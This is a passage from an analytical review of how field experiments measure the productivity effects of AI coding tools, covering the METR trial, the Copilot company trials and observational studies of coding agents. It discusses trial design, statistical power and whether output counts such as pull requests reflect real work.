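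In May 2012 they gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They gave 18 others its value in cash, US$300, and 79 nothing. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it. A 1% saving at five firms averages about 0.14% across all 35, which is too small for any accounts to show. Anyone who looked only at average costs would have concluded that the die didn't work.

When Atkin and colleagues asked the owners why they weren't using the new die, they most often said that their cutters were unwilling. More than 90% of the firms paid purely by the piece. The die slowed cutters down while they learned to use it, which reduced their pay, while the savings on leather went to the owner. Some workers appear to have told owners that the die was no good. One of the largest firms in the cluster, which paid its workers a monthly salary and a bonus, bought 32 of the dies, having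 received nothing from the researchers.

The researchers then tested this explanation with a second lottery among 31 of the firms that had the die. At each firm in one group, they explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a one-off bonus of about a month's wages each for showing the owner that they had mastered the die. Firms in the other group got only a reminder of the die's benefits and the offer of another demonstration. Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Five of them adopted it in the bonus group, and none did in the other. The two bonuses came to US$270 per firm, and the researchers estimated a typical firm's saving from the die at US$493 a month.

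A trial of a workplace tool therefore also tests the pay and management around it. Developers are rarely paid piece rates, but they too may have little to gain from a tool that makes their job less pleasant or less secure. A low average effect could reflect this lack of incentive as easily as a weak tool.

### Textile mills and what the control group receives

An experiment's control group needs to be defined as carefully as its treatment group. For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) gave free management consulting to large textile firms near Mumbai. All 20 experimental plants, 14 treatment and 6 control, received a one-month diagnosis of their problems. Only the treatment plants then received four months of help adopting 38 standard practices, such as recording defects daily and sorting the yarn store.

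The treatment plants went from using 26% of the practices to using 63%, while the control plants improved by 12 percentage points. Because the control plants also received a diagnosis, the trial measured the added value of help with implementation. A comparison with plants that had never met a consultant might have shown a larger effect. The early estimate of the productivity gain was 11%. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) gives a final estimate of about 17%, with extra profits of roughly $325,000 per plant per year.

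This problem is now worse in AI trials. Control workers in the Microsoft trial could use ChatGPT, and some got Copilot licences despite losing the lottery. Such a trial estimates the gain from one more AI tool, which may be small even if the gain from AI as a whole is large.

### Spillovers between colleagues

The treatment firms in the textile trial owned five other plants, which the consultants did not advise. These plants raised their use of the practices by 17.5 percentage points because the owners copied what they had seen working. The researchers had assigned each firm entirely to the treatment group or the control group. If they had split a firm's plants between the two groups, the control plants would have gained much of the benefit too, and the measured effect would have been smaller.

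Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose developers with AI submit twice as many pull requests, and colleagues without AI have to review them. The colleagues' own output falls, which widens the gap between the groups but is not a productivity gain.

A tool might also work only when the whole team has it. Dillon and colleagues tested this by splitting workers into two halves by the share of their close colleagues who also had Copilot. They found no significant differences, even in meetings. But in the half with the higher share, only 37% of close colleagues had access on average, so the trial provides little evidence about teams in which everyone does.

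### Knowing about the trial, and leaving it

Unlike patients in a blinded drug trial, developers know whether they have been given a coding agent. Developers who know they are being watched may work harder (the Hawthorne effect), and those who wanted the agent but were not assigned it may work less.

At Ctrip, Bloom and colleagues could check whether the office group had performed worse out of disappointment at not being chosen to work from home. They compared it with similar staff at the company's other call centre, in Nan Tong, and with eligible Shanghai staff who had never volunteered. The office group did no worse than either, so the gap came from the home workers' improvement. There is also decent evidence that the home workers were not just trying to impress. Those who later chose to return to the office had less reason to want the scheme to succeed, yet they kept up their performance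 in the final three months. The researchers also argue that the company was convinced enough to extend the scheme, but this is weaker evidence because managers could have mistaken a Hawthorne effect for a real gain. Nobody has an equally good check for developers, who may want to look slow without AI so that they can keep using it, or fast without it to protect their jobs.

People quitting during an experiment can also bias its result. Over the nine months, 35% of Ctrip's office group quit, compared with 17% of the home workers, and the office workers who quit tended to be weak performers. Their departure raised the average of those who remained, so the 13% estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. In AI trials, the more pressing problem now is that some developers refuse to join if they might have to work without AI.

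### Short trials and slow changes

How long a trial needs to run depends on what has to change. In the Microsoft trial, time spent on email fell within a month. Workers can reorganise an inbox alone, but shorter meetings need everyone's agreement, and meetings did not get shorter in six months of Copilot use. In the textile mills, directors who doubted the consultants tried the easiest changes in one corner of a factory first and moved on to harder ones once they saw results, so a three-month trial would have missed much of the change.

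Early results can also overstate a tool's lasting benefit. Weekly use of Copilot peaked at 55% when workers first got it, then settled at about 37%. When Bloom and colleagues returned to the mills in 2017, the treatment plants had dropped many of the practices they had adopted. The control plants had dropped some too, so the gap between the two groups was still about 20 percentage points.

Researchers can follow up over that sort of period because looms change slowly. Coding agents change quickly, so a two-year trial will give a precise result for a product no longer in use. Shortening the trial to two months will mean mostly measuring individual habits. I know of no design that avoids both problems, though repeating short trials on the same teams would at least show the direction of change.

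### Too few people to see the effect

Output varies a great deal from one developer to the next, and this variation can hide a real effect. With two equal groups, the total number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level is about

N = (5.6 × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation of output between workers and Δ is the effect. If σ is half of average output, detecting a 10% effect takes about 780 developers. Detecting a 3% effect takes about 8,700. These are the complier and intention-to-treat effects in the earlier example, so a company where the offer changes the behaviour of only 30% of staff needs eleven times as many people as one where everybody complies. A small trial that finds "no significant effect" has often found nothing either way.

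Repeated measurement makes estimates more precise, because comparing each worker with their own past removes much of the variation. Dillon and colleagues had at least four months of data from before the licences arrived. The textile trial had only 17 firms, but it had about 100 weeks of records from each plant, and the plants were very similar.

For very small samples, researchers can also calculate how often random assignment alone would produce a result as large as the one they saw. In the bonus trial of 26 football firms, if the same five firms would have adopted the die with or without the bonus, the chance that all five would land in the bonus group is about 2%. Bloom and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the mills, working through all 12,376 ways of choosing 11 treatment firms out of 17.

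### Firms that volunteer

Random assignment balances the groups within a trial but doesn't control who enters it. Of the 66 textile firms the consultants telephoned, 34 showed interest and 17 joined. Those that declined mostly said they didn't need help or couldn't spare the senior managers' time. The firms that joined were similar to the rest in assets and management scores, but they may still have had more to gain.

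In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), Hunt Allcott measured how much results can depend on which sites run a trial. Opower sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours', and electricity utilities tested the reports in 111 randomised trials. Although each trial was sound, predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101. Utilities in more environmentally minded areas had signed up early, and their customers responded more to the reports.

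Early trials of AI tools probably have the same bias, since a firm that expects nothing from a tool has little reason to test it. Selection within the firm may bias results in the opposite direction. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the Microsoft trial, most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the lottery because it gave them only a 50% chance of a licence. If those workers had the most to gain, the trial understated how much they would benefit.

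### Randomising workers, teams or tasks

Assigning individual workers is simple and makes good use of the sample. It suits tools that people use alone, and it is at its worst where colleagues share code, reviews and tips. Assigning whole teams keeps most spillovers inside one group and lets a team change how it works together. The price is a larger sample, because teammates resemble one another. The required number of people rises by a factor of

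1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the team size and ρ is the correlation in output between teammates. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 1.9 times as many people. Peng (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, records a mixture for the GitHub Copilot company trials, with lotteries by team in some places and by individual in others.

METR's 2025 trial randomised tasks rather than developers. Each developer works both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out, and a handful of people can supply a useful sample. But one task can affect the next. If a developer lets AI write part of the code and understands it less well as a result, a later task done without AI may take longer, which makes AI look better than it is. AI can also look worse than it is if useful lessons from a task done with it speed up a later one done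 without it.

Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI also takes the list of tasks as given. It can show that a task takes less time with AI, but not that people start doing different tasks, or that a team with AI needs fewer meetings or more reviewers. Measuring those changes requires randomising teams or whole firms and following them for much longer.

### Whether the results travel

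Sceptics of field experiments accept most of this but conclude that a trial's average, however precise, is a poor guide to the effect at other firms. The football die was the same in every factory, but whether a factory used it depended on how its cutters were paid. In the Microsoft trial, average use ranged from 6% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another, and a worker's firm predicted use far better than the industry did. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the wider evidence on generative AI, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found productivity gains of roughly 20 to 60% in controlled trials but 15 to 30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks.

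Every kind of evidence has to be generalised from the workplace where it was collected. A survey of enthusiastic developers at one company is no easier to apply to another company than a trial is, and it also has selection bias. Trials are therefore better than the alternatives, but that does not make them good enough for a forecaster who needs an actual number.

The second football trial provides a better reply. Atkin and colleagues offered workers a bonus and explained the conflict over pay to owners, which gave good evidence of why the first trial had come out as it did. An owner elsewhere can check whether staff lose money by using a new die, even though the 14% adoption rate may not hold there. Trials of AI could also test the reasons for a result by varying the training, the review rules or the share of a team with access, as well as the tool. Adding more sites would help less, as the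 Opower trials showed, unless they include some where people expect no gain.

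## Time to finish a task, with and without AI

A researcher who randomises access to AI still has to choose an outcome to compare. Counts of pull requests or lines of code are easy to collect, but AI can raise them without any more work getting done. If AI leads a developer to submit a three-hour feature as three pull requests instead of one, the count triples but the feature still takes three hours. AI may also use more lines of code than a person would to produce the same behaviour.

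Researchers can avoid both problems by fixing the list of tasks before assigning them and then measuring how many hours each one takes. A feature that takes three hours still takes three hours if the developer splits it into several pull requests, and padding the code doesn't get it done sooner. But the hours spent on a task won't show whether a developer with AI built a more ambitious version of it or left messier code for a colleague to deal with.

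### A web server and a logging service

Early experiments gave everyone the same task. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork, an online marketplace, in May and June 2022. They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to GitHub Copilot, which at that time suggested lines and functions as people typed. Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub and a third at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

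The task was to write a toy web server in JavaScript. It only had to turn the text of a request into the text of a response, not handle real network traffic. Participants could see the 12 tests their code had to pass. Their pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

People with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and people without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8%. The claim that Copilot makes developers "55.8% faster" comes from this result, although the gain in tasks per hour would be 126%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%. The averages leave out the roughly one quarter of participants who didn't finish, which weakens the randomisation. If Copilot helped some weak programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would count only in the Copilot group, and the true gain would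 be larger than reported.

In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) gave 96 Google engineers a harder task. The engineers started from an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, and had to add a service that logged messages from a fictional product, updating the build files and tests as well. A randomly chosen group turned on three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that edits code from a written request. This group took about 21% less time than the others after adjustment for differences between the engineers, but the confidence interval was wide. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports that this effect was not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for proficiency and familiarity with the task.

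The literature review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that every later study of a broader group of developers has found a smaller gain than the 2022 experiment. The experiment's use of a toy server as the task probably explains part of the difference. Erich Grunewald, commenting on Kokotajlo's *Linkpost* (2022) soon after GitHub announced the result, expected the gain to be an upper bound because so many examples of web servers are available online for a model to be trained on.

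Google's task depended on private infrastructure, so public examples would have helped less than with the web server. But in both tasks, none of the participants knew the code beforehand. Because a set task is new to everyone, it removes the advantage that an experienced maintainer would have over the AI.

### METR's early-2025 trial

For METR's trial, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, and had them bring their own work. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 commits (saved changes). The projects were, on average, ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

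Each developer listed real bugs and features that they wanted to work on, splitting anything that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. One task was to fix a function in stdlib, a JavaScript library, that divides text into sentences. The function was treating the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

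On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. METR gave them subscriptions to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that could edit files and run commands, and trained them to use it in a live call. Most used it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but no generative AI tools. They did the tasks in whatever order they preferred, usually recording their screens, and submitted the results to the project's normal review. They then reported how long they had spent before and after review.

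METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It considered a bonus per task instead, but that could have tempted them to rush or to split up their work. Hourly pay gives them no reason to hurry, but this is equally true with and without AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each.

### From 34% to 19%

Dividing one raw average time by the other gives a value of 34% for S, the proportional change in time when AI is allowed. However, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder. Before the coin toss, developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but it makes AI look worse than it is. Becker and colleagues therefore estimated the effect with a regression that compares tasks of similar forecast difficulty:

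log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task actually took, and AI is 1 if AI was allowed, as decided by a coin flip, and 0 if it wasn't. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything the forecast missed. For two tasks with the same forecast, β is the average difference in log time from allowing AI. A difference in log time corresponds to a ratio of times, so S = e^β − 1. The estimated β is about 0.174, which gives a slowdown of 19% (95% confidence interval about 2% to 39%).

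Adding F to the regression is safe because developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the assignment could not have influenced the forecasts. It also removes a good deal of noise, because they predicted actual times fairly well.

By a rough calculation, most of the drop from 34% to 19% comes from adjusting for difficulty. The AI-allowed tasks were 116/106, or about 1.09, times as hard, and 1.34 divided by 1.09 is about 1.22, so this adjustment alone lowers the estimate to about 22%. The rest of the drop probably comes from using logarithms, which give a few very long tasks less influence. But with logarithms, the formula for S is exact only if task times vary equally with and without AI. If AI makes times more variable, for example by sometimes saving an hour and sometimes wasting three, it raises the average time by more than e^β − 1, and 19% is too low.

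The interval only just excludes zero. Becker and colleagues got similar results with several other estimators, but a method that resampled developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider interval. The evidence that AI slowed these developers down is therefore moderate.

The evidence against a large speedup is much stronger. Even a 10% saving would lie well outside the trial's confidence interval. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts and paid them for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI would reduce completion time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The developers also expected AI to save them time, and afterwards still believed it had.

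### Where the time went

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, then analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and somewhat more of it idle.

The developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 4% waiting. If tasks took 19% longer overall, these two activities took up about 15 minutes for every 100 minutes that the same work would have taken without AI. That is close to the full 19-minute slowdown, before counting time spent prompting. Any time the developers saved on typing and searching was less than the time that prompting, reviewing and waiting added.

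Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not settle the other ten. Four of the five likely causes fit the rule that an agent saves time only if the overhead is less than its success rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand.

Because the AI was unreliable, developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. More than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded everything and solved it by hand.

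The developers knew their projects well, which reduces the time a task takes without AI. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they rated themselves as experienced in. It helped more on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points, such as when someone commits code) thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI.

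The size and complexity of the projects made mistakes more likely. One developer had to find and remove odd changes the AI had made in unrelated parts of the code. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which strange-looking line the project had to keep because of older data.

The fifth cause, overoptimism about AI, explains why developers kept choosing a tool that slowed them down, rather than why it did so.

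The evidence for these causes is uneven. A comparison within the trial supports familiarity as a cause, although METR warns that such subgroups are too small for firm conclusions. The trial couldn't make a similar comparison for project size, because every project was large. The evidence for size comes from developers' comments and from other experiments that found speedups on smaller, newer codebases.

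### One maintainer's tasks

One participant was the only active maintainer of jsdom, a JavaScript project of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. This developer did 19 tasks over a month of weekends, nine with AI allowed and ten without. Two of the AI tasks took much longer than expected. Writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of one hour, and a performance problem took just over four hours instead of 30 minutes.

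Cursor's agent had trouble writing the tests, even though they seemed well suited to AI because they were repetitive and the project had plenty of examples to copy. It didn't follow the conventions in neighbouring files, and it made up things to test instead of reproducing bugs that users had reported. After the maintainer rewrote the prompt several times, the agent would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong again, so the maintainer had to start a new session. On another task, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept proposing a constant that isn't in the official web specification and generated long justifications for adding it.

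The maintainer found some of this work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but did not think it was faster. The overruns alone are weak evidence, since the maintainer also misjudged how long tasks would take without AI, overestimating some and underestimating others. The account is more useful as an example of how an agent can produce plenty of acceptable code while taking up most of the developer's attention.

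### Could the trial itself have caused the slowdown?

The study had only 16 developers, but it randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and 246 tasks are enough to detect an effect of this size. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the result doesn't depend on one or two unusual people. The small number matters more for generalising, because the 16 were not a random sample. The confidence interval describes the effect on developers like them, not on the whole profession.

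The developers who had used Cursor before the trial (44%) were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, although many critics blamed the slowdown on inexperience. The slowdown was also similar when Becker and colleagues left out each developer's first eight AI tasks, and they saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. Beyond 50 hours, a single developer accounted for a speedup of about 25%. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had also had more than 100 hours of experience, and adding their tasks brought the speedup down to about zero. The trial therefore rules out a quick learning effect but has almost no data on experts. Switching editors is unlikely to explain the slowdown, since developers who used similar editors with and without AI were slowed down by 24%.

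Being in an AI experiment may have led people to use AI more than they normally would. METR had told them to use it only as much as they found helpful, but several admitted to sometimes using it unproductively. Those who said they had used AI as normal seemed to be slowed less than those who had experimented or used it as much as possible. The difference wasn't clear, and Becker and colleagues list overuse as an unsettled explanation for the slowdown.

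Task order may also have affected the result. If developers saved the tasks without AI for when they were freshest, work with AI would have looked slower by comparison. Nobody reported doing this, but METR could not see their whole working week.

Dropout could cause a more serious bias. If developers abandoned difficult tasks more readily when they couldn't use AI, the tasks they completed without it would be easier on average. Developers completed more tasks with AI than without, and the tasks completed with AI had longer forecasts. This is weak evidence of such a bias, since both differences could be due to chance. The regression adjusts for the forecasts, but not for difficulty that developers discover only after starting.

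METR's checks on unfinished tasks are fairly reassuring. Developers never got to seven of the no-AI tasks and six of the AI-allowed ones, and those who finished everything they had committed to still took 21% longer with AI. Developers dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the work had turned out to be too hard. They told METR that whether AI was allowed had played no part in those decisions, and METR reached the same conclusion after reviewing the tasks.

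Misreported hours are also unlikely to explain the slowdown. When Becker and colleagues used the length of the screen recordings instead, the slowdown was 25%, compared with 24% from self-reported times on the same tasks.

In the recordings, developers prompted no AI model in about 16% of tasks where AI was allowed, and used AI in about 6% of tasks where it wasn't. The coin flip therefore changed whether they used AI on about 78% of tasks. Treating 19% as an intention-to-treat effect and dividing by 0.78 gives a complier effect of about 24%. This estimate is approximate because developers who wrote no prompts often still used AI autocomplete.

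### Whether the code was as good

Comparing completion times can mislead if the code differs in quality. In METR's trial, the projects' own review kept standards roughly equal. Revisions after review took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, but this difference could be due to chance. The total times already include these revisions.

With AI allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work. This difference could be due to chance, and longer code may be more thorough or just wordier. The slowdown was smaller among developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if it came from doing each task more thoroughly.

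Review can miss faults that appear only when somebody else changes the code. Borg and colleagues tested for such faults in late 2024. In the first phase, developers extended a small Java web application for finding recipes, 39 of them with AI and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these versions at random and added another feature without AI. If AI-assisted code were harder to work with, the developers who received it should have taken longer than those who received the other code.

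Participants who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes and the others took 173, but this isn't clear evidence of a difference. The confidence interval runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more, so the AI-assisted code might have halved the time or added about a fifth to it. Automated quality scores and test coverage were almost identical. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect. About half of all the participants had worked with interruptions, so many of the times are estimates from memory.

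The study randomised which code each developer inherited, but not who used AI to write it. Developers in the first group used AI if they already preferred to, and more of the AI users were beginners in Java. That should have made the AI-assisted code worse, if anything, so the lack of visible harm is mildly encouraging. It is weak evidence about mature projects, because the application had only about 2,500 lines and each version went through a single further change. One participant using AI added 10,788 lines, most of them comments, tests and a large styling library. The submission's quality score was among the highest in the study, but a team would still have to maintain all those lines.

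AI may harm developers' understanding more than it harms their code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a browser game based on noughts and crosses. Half, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, so the study compares two ways of using AI and has no group that worked without it.

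The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot users, but they knew much less about the code they had produced. When shown a piece of their own code and an equivalent alternative, they correctly picked their own 59% of the time, not much better than guessing, compared with 96% for the chatbot users. The agent users were also worse at explaining what parts of their code were for, though just as good at predicting what a given change would do.

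All the students then had to extend their game using only the chatbot. The agent users did about as well as the others, despite starting from better code. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, and that their weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. These estimates are less certain than the main comparison, because the lottery assigned the tools but not the level of understanding. Even so, timing only the first task would have shown a gain from the agent that didn't carry over to the next one.

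This matters more for a new employee who spends most of their first year approving an agent's changes than for the developers in METR's trial. Those developers had years of knowledge to draw on, and a few AI-assisted tasks would not have eroded much of it.

### A measurement of early-2025 tools

METR's 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025 and is not an estimate for the coding agents of late 2026. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus and just after Cursor made its agent the default. Becker and colleagues warned that more reliable or faster models might speed up the same developers on the same projects. METR has since run a second trial with newer tools, but developers' reluctance to work without AI made its results hard to interpret.

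Running several AI agents at once also makes time per task harder to define. The jsdom maintainer used one agent on one task at a time, and later thought it would have been better to run all nine AI tasks in parallel, reviewing one agent's work while the others continued. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for an hour and each finishes a task. Each task took an hour from start to finish, but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. A trial that records time from start to finish could find no speedup for a developer who is getting three times as much done.

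## Counting output, from pull requests to released software

Counting what a developer completes in a week captures the gain from running several agents at once, which is missed when each task is timed separately. Counts also include work that nobody listed in advance, and companies already have the data because their version control systems record every change. The drawback is that a pull request can range from a one-word correction to a month of work.

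Counting output at several stages can also test whether higher output per developer leads to more released software. If AI raises pull requests by half but releases by only a tenth, either most of the extra work is being held up between the two stages, or part of the rise in pull requests did not reflect a real increase in output.

### Three company trials of code completion

The main randomised evidence on output comes from trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, at the consulting firm Accenture and at a large electronics manufacturer that the researchers don't name. Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and their co-authors, among them Peng, analysed the results for 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed 26.08% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

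26.08 ± 1.96 × 10.3 = about 6% to 46%

This is decent evidence that Copilot raised the count, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. The evidence also doesn't cover coding agents, because the trials began in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot was still a code-completion tool.

| Company | Developers | Increase in pull requests among users | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
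| Microsoft | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% |

Only Microsoft's interval excludes zero. The combined figure gives more weight to the more precise estimates, so Microsoft accounts for about 64% of it and the manufacturer for 6%, even though the manufacturer supplied most of the developers.

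One reason for the wide intervals is that pull requests are irregular. Microsoft's developers completed at least one in only 37% of weeks, and Accenture's in 13%. The other reason is that the treatment and control groups used Copilot at similar rates for much of the time. Microsoft announced the tool to its treatment group by email in September 2022, and only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but in April the company gave the control group access too, because some teams in that group had asked for it. Use therefore differed substantially for only about two months. The manufacturer randomised only the order of its invitations, and everybody had access within about six weeks. Accenture trained its treatment group and asked managers to encourage use, which brought uptake to about 60%, but its trial was small.

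Because these gaps were short, Cui, Peng and their co-authors gave more weight to the weeks in which use differed most between the groups. Their 26% estimate is a complier effect. The intention-to-treat effect, measured at Microsoft and Accenture before the control groups gained access, was only a 4.7% increase, with a standard error of 3.6. Someone who saw the two figures separately could easily take the 26% for a large gain and the 4.7% for a failed trial.

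Accenture started a fourth trial in April 2023 and abandoned it after layoffs that removed 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. The researchers left the trial out of the main result because the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

The researchers never saw the code, so they couldn't judge its quality, Demirer told Walsh in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*. They did have records of builds, which are attempts to turn source code into a working program. At Accenture, Copilot users ran 92% more builds, and their build success rate fell by about 17%. They may have been accepting suggestions and then running builds to test them. Microsoft's developers showed no clear drop in success rate.

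The studies involved different tools and different people, which makes these results easier to reconcile with METR's 19% slowdown. At Microsoft, newer employees completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, and longer-serving employees completed 13% more. That difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with METR's evidence that AI helps least on familiar work.

### How a count can rise without more work

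In METR's early-2025 trial, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They also produced 47% more lines of code for the same forecast amount of work, though that difference may be due to chance. On those averages, a task that would take 100 minutes and produce 100 lines without AI would take 119 minutes and produce 147 lines with it. A manager who tracked lines per hour would record a gain of about 24%, even though the task took longer.

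Pull requests are harder to pad because somebody usually has to approve each one, but their number can still rise without much benefit to users. Suppose a developer normally completes four a week. With an agent, the developer splits one of the four into three, adds an export button that no user has asked for, and fixes a bug that the agent introduced. The count rises from four to eight, but the export button is the only extra thing users get.

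Developers may split their work into more pull requests without intending to deceive anyone, because small pull requests are easier to review and an agent that writes the descriptions makes them less work to open. The count can also understate output if an agent leads people to attempt larger changes and submit each as a single pull request.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. According to Cui, Peng and their co-authors, a pull request at Accenture changes a client's live system and must pass several rounds of checks. Developers there completed 0.13 a week before the trial, compared with 0.86 at Microsoft. Comparing percentage changes accounts for the different starting points, but a 20% increase may still mean different things at the two firms.

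### Pull requests since the arrival of agents

The count is most likely to be inflated when a company makes it a target. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company had reached its target, mostly by using the agent Claude Code.

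This evidence is observational, since the developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. He and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They took the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% increase in output at the level of use developers had reached by April 2026. The raw doubling is larger because it also includes growth shared across the company, whatever its cause.

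Averaged over all the months after adoption, the estimated effect ranges from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The low estimates come from comparing adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. This avoids a known fault of the simpler method, which compares later adopters with early ones whose output is still rising. He and colleagues think the low estimates attribute some of the growth caused by AI to general changes over time. They may be right, but while the method is in dispute, the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size.

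The Copilot trials give some idea of how wrong difference-in-differences estimates can be. Cui, Peng and their co-authors also analysed their data this way, ignoring the lottery. They estimated an increase of 8% at Microsoft, compared with 27% using the lottery, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18%. The lottery estimates are noisy, so chance may explain much of the disagreement. But the differences run in opposite directions, so no simple adjustment would correct observational studies in general.

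In a second observational study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) examined Microsoft's rollout of two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in early 2026. They looked at engineers who were using either tool in the week of 5 January and predicted how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without the agents, based on the output of engineers who never used them. By the end of April the adopters had merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

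As a check, the researchers reran the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found a difference of about −1%, so the two groups' output was not already diverging. The check can't rule out that some engineers took up an agent in January because they had a busy stretch of coding ahead. But the effect of a busy stretch would probably have faded over four months, and the gain was still about 20% in March and April. Copilot had been available in these engineers' code editors for years, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to older AI tools, not from AI as a whole.

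Comparing different weeks for the same engineer gives a larger but less reliable estimate. Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this as an association because a week with few meetings leaves more time both for using agents and for merging code. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools. They acknowledge that their measure favours small, frequent pull requests and can miss added complexity.

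### Whether the extra pull requests were real work

At the company with the target, He and colleagues checked for gaming in four ways, starting with timing. If developers had simply started splitting their work into smaller pieces, the count should have jumped for everyone soon after the announcement. It rose by only about 10% then. Most of the gain came after each developer started using AI, and built up over about nine months.

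The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, and very small ones became rarer. Routine upkeep had not inflated the total. At April 2026 levels of AI use, pull requests of all kinds were up 1.8 times, new features 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times. Developers were also active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Timing is the most persuasive of these checks, but agents also make it easier to split up work, so some developers could have started gaming the count when they adopted one. The size check is weaker than it looks because AI may use more lines to make the same change. The averages from METR's trial suggest 47% more, which would turn a 35-line pull request into a 51-line one that does nothing extra. The check on types relies on pull request titles, which AI tools often write.

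The growth in bug fixes is also ambiguous, because developers may have been repairing old faults or new ones introduced by AI. He and colleagues found no sign of a surge in repairs. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise either.

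Outright gaming therefore seems a poor explanation for the increase, but none of the four checks measures how much the added code accomplished. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

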